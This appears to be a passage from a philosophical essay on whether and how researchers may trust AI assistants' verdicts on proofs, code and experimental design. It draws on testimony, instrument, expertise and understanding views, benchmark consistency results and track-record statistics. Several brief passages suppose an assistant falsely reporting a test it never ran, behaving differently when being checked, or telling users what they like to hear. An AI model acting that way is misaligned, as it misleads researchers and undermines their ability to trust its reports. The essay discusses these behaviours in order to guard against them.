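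Bell (2026) points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that most definitions of testimony also require the speaker to intend to communicate something. He presumes that current AI systems have no such intentions, so their output would not count as testimony under those definitions. Ori Freiman has proposed a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that conveys a proposition, comes from an algorithm with no human directly involved, and strikes the reader much as human testimony does. Bell doubts that this helps. A student might generate several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union, pick one and hand it in. Her professor might recognise it as machine-written but still learn something about Soviet media from it. The essay may fall outside Freiman's definition because a human chose it, even though the professor seems to have learned from a machine's output in the ordinary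 way.

Bell also thinks Hauswald's definition is too broad. Tree rings reliably indicate a tree's age, so under the definition they would count as an epistemic authority on it. This is odd, but people can still justifiably believe what the rings indicate. The breadth of the definition matters more for preemption, where an authority's verdict replaces a layperson's own reasons. Constantin and Grundmann allow this because the authority has already evaluated the layperson's evidence, which tree rings don't do. An assistant that has the whole proof comes much closer to meeting that condition. But Hauswald's account doesn't require such an evaluation, so it gives a researcher who accepts it reason to believe a reliable assistant but not yet to discard her own reading of the proof.

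### Objections from understanding and responsibility

*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) denies that high accuracy makes an AI system an expert. It draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's intellectual abilities, and argues that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack and abilities that they don't exhibit. The Zurich bioethics institute IBME adds, in its notice *New Publication*, that the argument covers large language models and leaves AI only weak authority, in certain contexts. But *Experts or Authorities?* allows that a person who successfully makes a system part of her own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. The researcher's readers can use this idea to ask whether she and the assistant together are trustworthy, but it is less useful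 to her because, as part of the hybrid, she still has to decide whether to believe the assistant.

The claim about abilities is easiest to accept for a system that returns only a classification. An assistant that explains why the third lemma fails, and answers follow-up questions about it, shows the signs of understanding that people ordinarily look for in one another. Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider such signs misleading. They deny that language models form beliefs or models of the world, and list seven ways they differ from human judges, including in experience, causal reasoning and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). They worry that plausible wording replaces evaluation and gives users "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". Their argument is a good reason not to judge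 an assistant by its fluency, but it doesn't show that the assistant's verdicts on proofs are wrong, any more than Bertha's injury makes her reports of deer wrong.

One of Mizrahi's own two objections is that language models are "bullshit machines", in the philosophers' sense of bullshit as speech produced without regard for the truth. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is fair, since a thermometer has no regard for the truth either and can be very accurate.

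The other objection is that language models cannot take responsibility for their outputs, which is also why Sparrow and Flenady think people have to accept responsibility for them. Koskinen writes in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* that scientists manage their dependence on one another through trust between people who can answer for their work, under the control of institutions. An AI application can't take part in such a relationship, so scientists can only rely on it. Koskinen calls this reliance blind because the application is opaque, meaning that nobody can follow how it gets from input to output.

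Koskinen's objection isn't about accuracy, so a better track record would not answer it. But the objection bears more on how a scientific community should organise itself than on what one researcher may believe. If the assistant is right about nine proofs in ten, the researcher has good reason to suspect the third lemma, whether or not she could blame anyone for a false alarm.

### Trusting it as an instrument

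Philosophers developed much of the instrument view in work on computer simulations. In *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, Symons and Alvarado (2019) argue that trust in a simulation must rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory, and that without these a simulation is little better than speculation. They stress that scientific investigation has stricter norms than everyday life. A traveller may be entitled by default to believe a passer-by's directions to her hotel, but a scientist has no such entitlement to believe a simulation.

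By this standard, an assistant starts at a disadvantage. A simulation of the solar system rests on equations that physicists have tested separately, but no established theory explains why a language model should be right about a proof. The researcher therefore has to rely mostly on evidence and engineering.

Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for Trust*, ask how anyone can be justified in believing a computation that no human can follow. A program with 100 yes-or-no branches can have 2^100 paths through it, or about 10^30, which is far too many to test. Their answer, *computational reliabilism*, is that a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, and that she can have evidence of reliability without seeing inside the process. They list four indicators:

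- *Verification and validation*: the program computes what its designers meant it to compute, and its results match the world.
- *Robustness analysis*: the result survives changes to the model and its assumptions.
- *A history of successful and failed implementations*: earlier uses have shown where the method works and where it doesn't.
- *Expert knowledge*: people who understand the method and its subject have judged it suitable.

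A hearer could look for these indicators as evidence when she has to choose between informants like Rebecca and Umar, one reliable and one not.

The researcher can validate the assistant on proofs she already knows to be correct or flawed, and test its robustness by rewording her questions. Verification is harder to adapt because she has no written design to check the assistant against. Training, rather than a programmer, produced whatever procedure it uses to judge proofs.

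An assistant with a high success rate can also make a disastrous error. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that "statistically insignificant but serious" errors, however rare, are reason enough to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable. Durán has since defended reliabilism by adding conditions meant to prevent such errors. If an assistant reviews 200 scripts correctly and then approves one that overwrites the researcher's raw data, its success rate is still 99.5 percent, but she would be right to stop taking its word on scripts that can delete files.

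### Duede's argument that it is neither

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that language models depend on. He argues that this justification differs in kind from their justification for relying on instruments or experts.

In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation frees an electron from a gas, that electron frees others, and the cascade produces a measurable charge. Physics guarantees this under the right conditions, so the user doesn't have to understand it. Similarly, astronomers improved their telescopes before anyone could explain how the lenses magnified. But no such causal chain connects a neural network's output to the thing it describes. Although a simulation also lacks this chain, scientists trust it because they can justify the mathematical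 principles behind it. They can write out all of a neural network's arithmetic, but they don't know what general rules that arithmetic implements or when those rules fail.

The comparison with experts also fails at another point. Duede imagines a physicist who can't follow a proof but believes the theorem because the mathematician who proved it is well regarded and other mathematicians have reviewed her proof. Her reputation and their reviews are evidence that there are good reasons to believe the theorem, but only because someone has examined the proof itself. Duede says that if a neural network has reasons, nobody can examine them. The interpretability methods he discusses try to explain a network's behaviour by estimating how its output would change with a different input. Scientists don't usually have to infer a colleague's reasons from how he would have answered a different question.

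Duede does not think test scores are enough either. Networks that score equally well on a test can behave very differently in use, and many fields have so many different unusual cases that no test set covers them all. He suggests the justification will have to come from experiments on the networks themselves.

Duede was writing about systems that predict and classify. An assistant, unlike them, states its reasons. If it objects that the third lemma treats messages from the same conversation as independent, the researcher can check this herself without knowing what happened inside the network. Duede agrees that opacity doesn't matter where scientists can verify an output independently. His argument applies more strongly when she asks whether the project is worth three months, because she can't verify the answer and the assistant's reasons may not settle it.

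Majszak and Sartori (2026) respond differently to the failure of the old categories, suggesting in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that AI may be a new case in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. In their view, the analogy with experts was meant to prove only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

### Reasoning as if it were a testifier

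Bell proposes that philosophers use a human testifier as a *model* of the AI system rather than redefine anything. Like scientists using a model, they would reason about the familiar case and apply the conclusion to the unfamiliar one. He takes the conditions for this, with small changes, from the philosopher Mary Hesse. The two cases must share observable features, those features must give the human testifier the property of interest, and no known difference may interfere. For example, people prefer the expert with the better track record because a track record indicates who is likely to be right. AI systems also have track records, which are no less informative because the systems lack intentions, so the same preference applies to AI systems.

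Bell's main illustration is an argument by Amber Ross, who adapts Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert whose reasoning one can't follow. Ross would allow deference to an opaque AI system only if neither people nor transparent systems have done the task on the same scale, transparent systems can't practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque system in the time available. Bell points out that if it were enough that nobody had done the task yet, people would be excused from checking things they could easily check. Under Ross's conditions, the researcher would not be justified in taking the assistant's word that her data loader pairs activations with the right labels, since a short test script could settle it.

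Bell also allows the imagined testifier to be as unusual as the AI system requires. For a medical chatbot with a flat manner, one can imagine a nurse who shows no emotion. For the researcher's assistant, one might imagine a consultant who always has reasons to offer, but whose answers sometimes depend on how she words the question. Every few months, his firm replaces him with a different person of the same name. Bell concedes that the method is less useful for questions about a system's internals, such as how training on human feedback affects the justification its outputs provide.

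### What to do with such a source

A researcher can't assume that a new release of an assistant is as reliable as the last one, just as she couldn't assume that a new consultant is as good as the old one or that a redesigned thermometer has the same errors as its predecessor. On Hauswald's account, too, the new release's own outputs have to be reliable. An older release from the same company provides some evidence that they are, but the researcher should keep a set of proofs and scripts with known answers and try each new release on them. She needs to do this even if Ferrario and his co-authors are right, because the hybrid she forms with the assistant changes whenever the assistant does.

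Rewording the question is also worthwhile on any of these views. Suppose the assistant is right about 80 proofs in 100 however she words the question, and each answer on the other 20 is a coin toss, so its overall accuracy is 90 percent. If she asks about every proof twice, in different words, she can expect the two answers to agree on 90 proofs and the shared answer to be right on 85 of those, or 94 percent. The answers will conflict on the remaining ten, and she should read those proofs herself. The calculation is the same whether she treats a conflict as inconsistent testimony or as measurement error.

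A researcher should check whichever of the assistant's reasons she can. The expert-witness and instrument views differ more over the reasons she can't check. A human expert who volunteers an argument risks embarrassment if it is bad, so his willingness to give one is some evidence that it is good. The assistant runs no such risk and will produce reasons for right and wrong answers alike. The researcher would have to test whether its explanations look any different when it is wrong.

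A researcher's justification for believing a new assistant before testing it depends on whether the assistant is a witness or an instrument. Someone who counts its output as testimony, and thinks testimony deserves belief by default, might say she is justified. But even He and Yang, whose 2025 account of "artificial testimony" follows Thomas Reid, attach a condition. As Mizrahi quotes them, belief is justified by default if the system robustly displays artificial counterparts of truthfulness and caution. A researcher would need some experience of the system to know that it does.

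The two views also differ on what evidence of dishonesty shows. If a witness lies about one thing, a court may doubt the rest of her testimony, whereas a thermometer that fails above 50 degrees may still be accurate at 20. Suppose the assistant reports running a test that it never ran. On the witness view, this is a reason to doubt its verdicts on proofs as well, but on a simple instrument view it isn't, as long as its record on proofs remains good. The witness view is the safer guide here, because a record is informative only if the assistant behaves in use as it did when someone was checking. Unlike a thermometer, a system that was rewarded in training for satisfying its graders might behave differently when it is being checked.

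The last difference concerns publication. On Hauswald's account, the researcher can be justified in believing the assistant's verdict even if nobody answers for it. Koskinen holds that science depends on people who can answer for their work, and for Sparrow and Flenady, even the researcher's own belief requires someone to accept responsibility for the verdict. She can accept it herself, but then she needs an answer when a reader asks why the bound holds. If she hasn't checked the proof, she should at least be able to say which release of the assistant checked it and how often it was right on similar proofs whose status she already knew.

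## The view that researchers must understand what they accept

When a reader asks why the probe's error bound holds, the alignment researcher can cite the assistant's record on similar proofs. That record is a reason to believe the bound, but it doesn't explain why the bound holds. According to the last of the four views, she should not accept the bound in her own research until she can explain it, even if the assistant is never wrong.

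Philosophers often illustrate the difference with a house fire. A fire marshal tells a young girl that faulty wiring burned down her house. She now knows the cause from a good source, but she has no idea how faulty wiring starts a fire. Unlike the marshal, she couldn't say whether the neighbours' house is in danger or what would have prevented the fire.

The philosopher Alison Hills describes what the girl lacks as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and infer the claim from the reason behind it. Given a similar but not identical reason, she can also work out the corresponding conclusion. Suppose the researcher's bound holds because each test conversation is independent of the others, so that flukes tend to cancel out. If she understands this, she will see that the bound may fail when she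 collects fifty conversations from each user, whereas if she has only taken the assistant's word for the bound, she may apply it anyway.

A speaker can pass on the fact that q in one sentence, but the hearer has to develop the abilities herself. Jäger bases his objection to preemption on this difference in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*. He calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" because it calls for surrender to an authority, and contrasts it with a Socratic authority, who helps other people understand. An assistant can play either role, depending on whether the researcher asks for a verdict or for help seeing why the lemma holds.

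Checking a proof isn't enough for understanding either. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student in 1985 on a handwritten proof of Johan Håstad's switching lemma, until he felt he had checked every step. When he presented it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, which Fortnow couldn't give. He says he only really understood the lemma years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it. As a student he had assessed the reasons himself rather than deferring to Håstad, but he still couldn't have done most of what Hills requires.

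### Mistaking an assistant's understanding for one's own

A researcher who wants to accept only what she understands must be able to tell when she understands something, and people are bad at this. In experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and his co-authors, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, tried to write out how the devices worked, and then lowered their ratings. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists are prone to the same mistake about their own explanations.

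AI tools may make it worse. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, distinguish three illusions:

- *Explanatory depth*: people who rely on someone else's knowledge, or on an algorithm's output, tend to mistake it for their own. A scientist who uses AI to model a phenomenon may therefore think she understands the phenomenon better than she does.
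- *Exploratory breadth*: if everyone prefers questions that AI tools can handle, scientists may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones that suit the tools.
- *Objectivity*: scientists may think that an AI tool has no standpoint, or that it represents all of them, when it carries the standpoints of its training data and its developers.

In "Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research", Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett warn of a science in which "we produce more but understand less", and in which a few methods and viewpoints crowd out the rest. They don't say that scientists should never use AI.

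The alignment researcher could fall into all three. She might read the assistant's clear account of the third lemma and feel that she could have written it. Because the assistant designs probe experiments quickly, she might keep testing hypotheses about probes and forget the questions about lying that she couldn't settle with any probe. If the company that built the assistant also built the model she is studying, she has a specific reason to ask whose standpoint the assistant's advice reflects.

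Only the illusion of depth directly supports a duty to understand. A researcher could understand all her conclusions perfectly and still be working on a narrow set of questions, or one that suits a single company. The remedy for those problems is a greater variety of methods and people. The argument is also more a prediction than a finding about scientists at work. Messeri and Crockett based it on about a hundred papers, proceedings and books, according to HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*. Later critics, including Quattrociocchi and colleagues, have described a similar false sense of knowing, but the best evidence for it still comes from experiments like Keil's, in which people misjudged how well they understood zips rather than an assistant's proofs.

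Those experiments do suggest a remedy, which is to try to produce a causal explanation. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson notes that the attempt breaks the illusion, then asks whether the correction carries over to similar things that people haven't tried to explain. Until that is clear, the researcher should test herself on each lemma separately. She could close the assistant's window and write out why the lemma holds, then change one assumption and predict what goes wrong.

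### When nobody understands the step

The demand that each researcher understand everything she accepts is too strong. Hardwig's reason was that no single author of the particle physics paper he discussed understood all of it. Mathematicians aren't in a much better position. Fortnow admits in Computational Complexity that he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result in his own field, although he had seen its authors give talks on it. He says you sometimes have to trust the authors and the people who, he hopes, have read the paper.

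Hardwig's argument is compatible with a weaker demand, that *somebody* should understand each step. In the physics collaboration, every number came from people who knew how they had produced it and could answer questions about it. Koskinen thinks AI breaks this arrangement, because a neural network is opaque even to the people who built it, so they can't take full responsibility for its output either. She concludes that the best available account of why scientists may depend on one another doesn't cover science that depends on AI, and that nobody yet has a satisfactory account that does.

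Uwe Peters disagreed, Koskinen answered that the problem remained, and Peters replied again in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024). He argues that developers can be responsible for an opaque system's processing, and that methods for explaining AI outputs can supply reasons that others can examine. He adds that full transparency may be too much to ask. All empirical science involves induction, which can always go wrong, so scientists who don't use AI are also uncertain about their conclusions. A chemist, for example, takes responsibility for her measurements without knowing every impurity that might have affected them.

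*Of opaque oracles* offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. AlphaFold2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Nobody can follow how it reaches a particular prediction, but researchers have compared its predictions with shapes that other scientists had measured, and those researchers are accountable in the ordinary way. On this account, somebody has to be accountable for the tests, but not for each step inside the network.

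That seems a good reply where such tests exist. The alignment researcher can find people to take responsibility for the assistant's record on proofs, or compile the record herself. She can't do the same for its advice that the project deserves three months, because nobody has a set of projects with known answers to test such advice against. Koskinen's problem remains for that advice, though it is then as much a lack of evidence as of accountability.

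### Starting from the answer

A researcher can also accept a conclusion first and understand it later. A recent example involves two old problems in computer science. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps, and for decades nobody could lower either exponent. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic sent two specialists an algorithm that did so. An internal version of its model Claude had found the algorithm without human input, while working on a question about cryptography.

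Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) report in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* that they "worked to understand, simplify, strengthen, and extend" the result. The exponents fall only from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent by itself would save less than 2 percent of the work, and the algorithm's enormous overheads would outweigh that saving. The existence of a faster 3SUM algorithm is therefore of little practical use. Nearly all the result's value lies in what people can learn from why it is true, which is a point in favour of the understanding view.

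Both problems reduce to computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Fast methods for multiplying matrices break the job into a branching tree of smaller multiplications. The new algorithm follows only the branches that the selected entries need. Each entry needs one small multiplication of its own and shares the rest with many other entries, so the total stays low. The two specialists had tried similar approaches with a different algebraic identity and failed. The identity that works, which Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, has the sparse structure that makes the sharing possible.

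By Hills's standard, they came to understand the result. They explained it in their own words for readers who don't know the field's terminology. They applied it to new cases, deriving a version that answers queries one at a time and using it to refute three further conjectures. They can also state its limits. The technique needs one dimension of the matrices to be very small, and it doesn't help with finding four numbers in a list that sum to zero. They had also generated slightly faster algorithms with Claude, but left them out because they were much more complicated.

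Karingula and Lovett (2026) went further in the same direction. In *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, they gave up some speed for a simpler argument, in which each entry is the sum of six shared products minus one private product. The version they use has at most about seven shared products for every hundred entries, which makes the saving easy to see. They too had help from AI, which explored possible simplifications while they directed the work and judged the results. They treat the reductions from 3SUM and APSP as black boxes, so even a paper written for clarity takes some established results as given.

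A defender of the understanding view could fairly answer that the specialists didn't publish until they understood, and may not have believed the algorithm until they had worked through it. The case does show that understanding can begin with a finished answer from an AI system. But it also depends on the fact that a mathematical proof contains the reasons for its conclusion, so people can work back from the conclusion to the reasons. A researcher who gets only the assistant's judgment that a project is promising has much less to work back from.

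### Why deferring on philosophy seems worse

Hills developed her account for moral questions. In her example, Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat, begins to wonder whether it is wrong and asks a friend whose judgment is usually good. The friend says it is wrong, and Eleanor believes it without thinking further. Many people feel that something is amiss. Yet if a friend who knew some chemistry told her that two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed, nobody would expect her to work out the reaction before believing it. Deferring on whether free will is compatible with determinism, or on what knowledge is, seems odd in the same way as deferring about meat.

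Philosophy's lack of agreed experts does not fully explain why Eleanor's deference seems odd. People who have spent their careers on free will still disagree about it, so for almost any authority she might follow, she could find an equally qualified one who says the opposite. That is a good reason not to believe either on their word alone. But economists also disagree about many things, and a person who takes one economist's word on the minimum wage seems careless rather than odd. Eleanor's deference would still seem odd even if every moral philosopher agreed with her friend, although her belief would then have much better support.

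The lack of feedback is the more basic problem, because it helps to explain why there are no agreed experts. A chemist who is wrong about a reaction can find out that afternoon, but a philosopher can hold a false theory for life without anything going wrong, so nobody can compile a track record that would identify the better judges. Experts don't need feedback on every claim, however. Geologists can't rerun the asteroid impact that preceded the extinction of the dinosaurs, but they study it with methods that have worked on questions whose answers they could check. Philosophers also get some feedback, from contradictions and counterexamples. An assistant's judgment that a philosophical argument is invalid therefore deserves more credence than its judgment that the premises are true.

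Perhaps the problem with deferring is instead that philosophical questions are worth thinking through for oneself. If a machine had a perfect record on every question that people can check, and there were good grounds for extending that record to philosophy, a philosopher would be justified in believing its answer that free will is compatible with determinism. But she would have gained very little, because she wanted to know *how* they are compatible. The value of thinking a question through therefore explains why deferring can be a waste, but not why it would be unjustified. That value also depends on what the answer is for. A doctor who has to decide tonight whether to continue a treatment may reasonably take an ethicist's advice, since the patient benefits from the right decision no matter who worked it out.

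This bears on the last of the alignment researcher's five questions, whether to define lying as a gap between a model's internal state and its output. Alignment has no settled body of experts on such questions, but experiments can partly test the answers. If lying is such a gap, a probe trained on lies the model told under instruction should also respond to lies it tells unprompted. A failure would be evidence against either the probe or the definition. But no current experiment can show whether the definition will cover the kinds of deception that matter in future systems.

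Thinking things through has a more practical value in alignment research than in academic philosophy. Alignment researchers want safe systems, and they wouldn't reject a correct definition of lying because an assistant had found it. But a researcher has to apply the definition when she labels her data, and decide, for example, whether a model lies when it plays a character or says something true in order to mislead. If she accepted the definition on the assistant's word, she would have to ask it about every hard case, and she might not notice if its answers became inconsistent. She doesn't necessarily have to understand the definition herself, since a colleague who did could label the data for her.

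For now, the main reason for a researcher not to defer to an assistant on conceptual questions is that there is little evidence of how reliable its answers are. If evidence showed they were reliable, she could believe an answer before understanding it, though she would still need to understand it to use it.

### Believing, building on and publishing

A researcher can be justified in believing a result that she has neither understood nor checked. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was, roughly, that every algorithm for a standard logic problem called 3-SAT needs a running time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow writes "I have not verified the proof myself" but considers it safe to assume that the hypothesis is false. He had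 good grounds, because OpenAI had supplied a machine-checked version, Anthropic had released its own proof, and two other researchers had posted simpler ones. He recommends one of the simpler proofs to readers who want to understand the result.

Building on a result takes more, because she has to know under what conditions it holds. Theorists who used 3SUM offer a good model. Many of them believed that no algorithm could lower its exponent, mostly because so many people had tried. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft that gives this reason but describes it as "not mathematical evidence". But the theorists proved conditional theorems, such as "if 3SUM is hard, then so is this other problem". These theorems remained true when the belief turned out to be false. Some became useful as algorithms, since a method for turning one problem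 into another also solves the first once someone finds a fast way to solve the second. Others lost only their practical import. For example, whether a fast algorithm can find three points on a line is an open question again.

The November post that reproduces the draft does the same, stating at the start that it assumes the AI companies' proofs are correct. The alignment researcher could likewise write "assuming the third lemma" wherever she uses her bound. Then, if the lemma turns out to be false, she and her readers will know which conclusions to withdraw.

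Researchers who publish an argument also have a duty to other people. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), written by an advisory group of mathematicians, describes the traditional norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves, take full responsibility for it, give talks and answer questions. The group notes that AI can now produce arguments for people who can do none of this. The Association for Human Mathematics, or AHM (2026), goes further. After OpenAI released more than 700 files of mathematics at once, the association urged mathematicians to stop working with the company and return to a science that "centers human understanding".

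Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, reject much of what such norms presuppose. They argue that a scientist may appropriately publish a main result that is false and unjustified, and that she doesn't believe. They say the physicist William H. Bragg broke the usual norms of assertion in the early twentieth century and still did successful science. They also argue that science in the long run depends on not holding published conclusions to those norms. One possible reason is that if scientists published only what they believed, unpopular hypotheses would have few defenders, and the field would find out more slowly when one of them was right.

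Their argument would allow the researcher to publish her bound as a conjecture worth testing, even if she doubts it, but not to say she has verified a proof when she hasn't. Colleagues expect to argue over a paper's conclusion, but they usually take the author's word about what she did, so a false claim of verification would mislead them about how much checking is left to do.

She can be open about how much she understands. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the company's own refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, appeared in a repository with the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". A paper with such labels can still be correct and useful. Alman and Vassilevska Williams instead took full responsibility for their paper, which they finished writing before Anthropic ran the machine check. If the researcher wants to present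 the bound as her own theorem, she should be able to take the same responsibility and explain to a seminar which assumption the third lemma needs and what happens without it.

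## What a track record shows, and where it stops

A researcher who hasn't checked a proof can at least tell readers how often the assistant was right on similar proofs. All four views need such a record at some point. A defender of preemption uses it to show that the assistant is the better judge, a defender of total evidence uses it to decide how much weight to give the assistant's verdict, and someone who treats the assistant as an instrument has little other evidence that it is reliable. Even a researcher who wants to understand every result can use the record to choose which results are worth the effort.

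Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about a subject she can't judge. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- *Arguments*: what each expert says for his own view and against his rival's.
- *Agreement*: how many other experts take each side.
- *Appraisals*: what people who can judge expertise think of each expert, including his credentials.
- *Interests and biases*: what each expert stands to gain from a particular answer.
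- *Past record*: how often each expert has been right before.

A novice often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she can notice who answers objections and who avoids them. Goldman warns that a well-coached speaker may look better informed without being so. These signs are even less reliable in an assistant, which is fluent whether or not it is right.

Agreement among assistants is weaker evidence than it seems, because even assistants from different companies learn from much the same text and share some mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on groups of four closely related easy questions. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, though the models had very little trouble with the other three. A researcher who put that question to three assistants could easily get three wrong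 answers.

An assistant's credentials are mostly test results, a track record that other people compiled on questions the researcher didn't choose. They can help her decide which assistant to try, but she still has to ask whether the test questions resemble hers.

Past record is the best of Goldman's five sources of evidence for judging an assistant. Goldman points out that a novice can sometimes check a record even when she can't follow the expert's reasoning. She may not understand how an astronomer calculates the date of an eclipse, but she can see whether it happens on that date. A human adviser won't answer 200 questions with known answers to prove himself, but an assistant can do so in an afternoon, and again in new conversations.

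A developer's interests affect whether an assistant's good record on tests will continue elsewhere. Developers earn money when users come back, and they train assistants partly on people's ratings of answers. Both push answers towards what users like to hear.

One objection to Goldman's list is that a novice would need some expertise to apply it well. This objection applies less to an alignment researcher than to a layperson, because she can check many of the assistant's proofs and scripts herself and keep her own record of the results.

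### From checked answers to an error rate

Suppose the researcher gives the assistant 100 proofs whose status she knows, and it judges all of them correctly. This doesn't mean that it never makes mistakes. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of no errors in 100 independent proofs would be (1 − *p*)^100. That is 37 percent if the error rate is 1 percent, and still about 5 percent if the rate is 3 percent. Statisticians summarise this as the *rule of three*: after *n* answers with no errors, one can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

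Her best single estimate is lower. If she started by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of an error on the next proof at 1 in 102. She can use that estimate for a single lemma. But if she plans an argument that depends on 50 of the assistant's verdicts, and a single wrong verdict could ruin it, the chance of at least one mistake is about 39 percent at her best estimate and 78 percent at a 3 percent error rate. She would need 300 proofs without an error to bring the upper limit down to 1 percent.

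She also needs enough flawed proofs in her set. If 95 of the 100 were sound, an assistant that approved everything would be right 95 times. But it would be just as likely to approve a flawed proof as a sound one, so its approval would have a likelihood ratio of 1, which is no evidence that a proof is sound. She should therefore count its errors on sound and flawed proofs separately.

### An average over unlike questions

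Suppose a researcher checks 200 of the assistant's answers over several months, and 190 are right. Most of the 200 answer routine questions, such as whether a function's output matches its description, but 20 concern the design of experiments.

| Kind of question | Right answers | Share right | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 177 of 180 | 98% | 95% to 99.7% |
| Experimental design | 13 of 20 | 65% | 41% to 85% |
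| All | 190 of 200 | 95% | 91% to 98% |

If she now asks whether her experiment tests her hypothesis, the assistant's overall record suggests a 1 in 20 chance of a wrong answer, but its record on design questions suggests about 7 in 20. She needs to know its domain-specific reliability, meaning how often it is right on this kind of question. Twenty answers aren't enough to measure that well, and the confidence interval includes 50 percent. If she would have got 14 of the 20 right herself, she has no evidence that the assistant is a better judge of design than she is.

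Philosophers and statisticians call the choice of group the *reference class problem*. The researcher could narrow "design questions" to those about probes, and then to those about probes trained on lies told under instruction, but she would soon have only one or two cases in each group, too few to support an estimate. A broad group hides differences, so it makes sense to split it where she has some reason to expect one, as long as she can still check enough answers in each part.

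A researcher's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide to where to split the record. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models across 19 kinds of elementary question and found that the kinds that were easier for people tended to be harder for the models. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had more trouble counting objects in pictures. So an assistant that has just corrected a difficult proof may still misread a plot of a probe's errors.

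### Right once or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* tests whether models answer easy questions consistently. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group require the same reasoning but differ in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each question from every model.

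The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8 percent on a stricter score, the chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or sixteen right answers in a row. Small differences between models grew under the stricter score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on sixteen.

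Some drop is inevitable, because a single error among the sixteen answers counts as a failure. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers independently had a 97.8 percent chance of being right, it would get all sixteen right about 70 percent of the time. It got all sixteen right 92.4 percent of the time, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. On a given question, it had a 97.9 percent chance of being right at least once in four tries and a 97.5 percent chance of being right all four times. Repeating a question in the same words would therefore have exposed almost none of its errors.

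Changing the question is a better check. For the twelve best models, only one question caused trouble in most groups of four that had any wrong answer. With code, a researcher could rename the variables and reorder the functions before asking again.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so their figures aren't error rates for ordinary use, but they show how much reliability depends on the release and its settings. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7 percent on the stricter measure, and Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent. On mathematical and algorithmic questions, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5 percent at high reasoning effort and 55.1 percent at low. The release can also change without the user choosing it, as when Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash before the tests and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researcher should record the release and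 settings beside each checked answer, or she may end up averaging results across different releases and settings.

### Which answers get checked

Most researchers remember the times an assistant let them down instead of deliberately keeping a record, and those memories are a biased sample. Suppose the assistant gives 200 verdicts on code in a year and 20 are wrong. Five of the mistakes crash a program, so the researcher notices them, but the other 15 only change a number slightly. If she counts every answer that never caused trouble as right, she will think the assistant is 97.5 percent accurate when the true figure is 90. Checking only the answers that look suspicious would instead make the assistant seem worse than it is.

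She can avoid both biases by thoroughly checking a random tenth of the answers, however plausible they look. This is tedious, but it is the only way she will learn about mistakes that look like correct answers. Training may favour such mistakes if reviewers tend to miss them.

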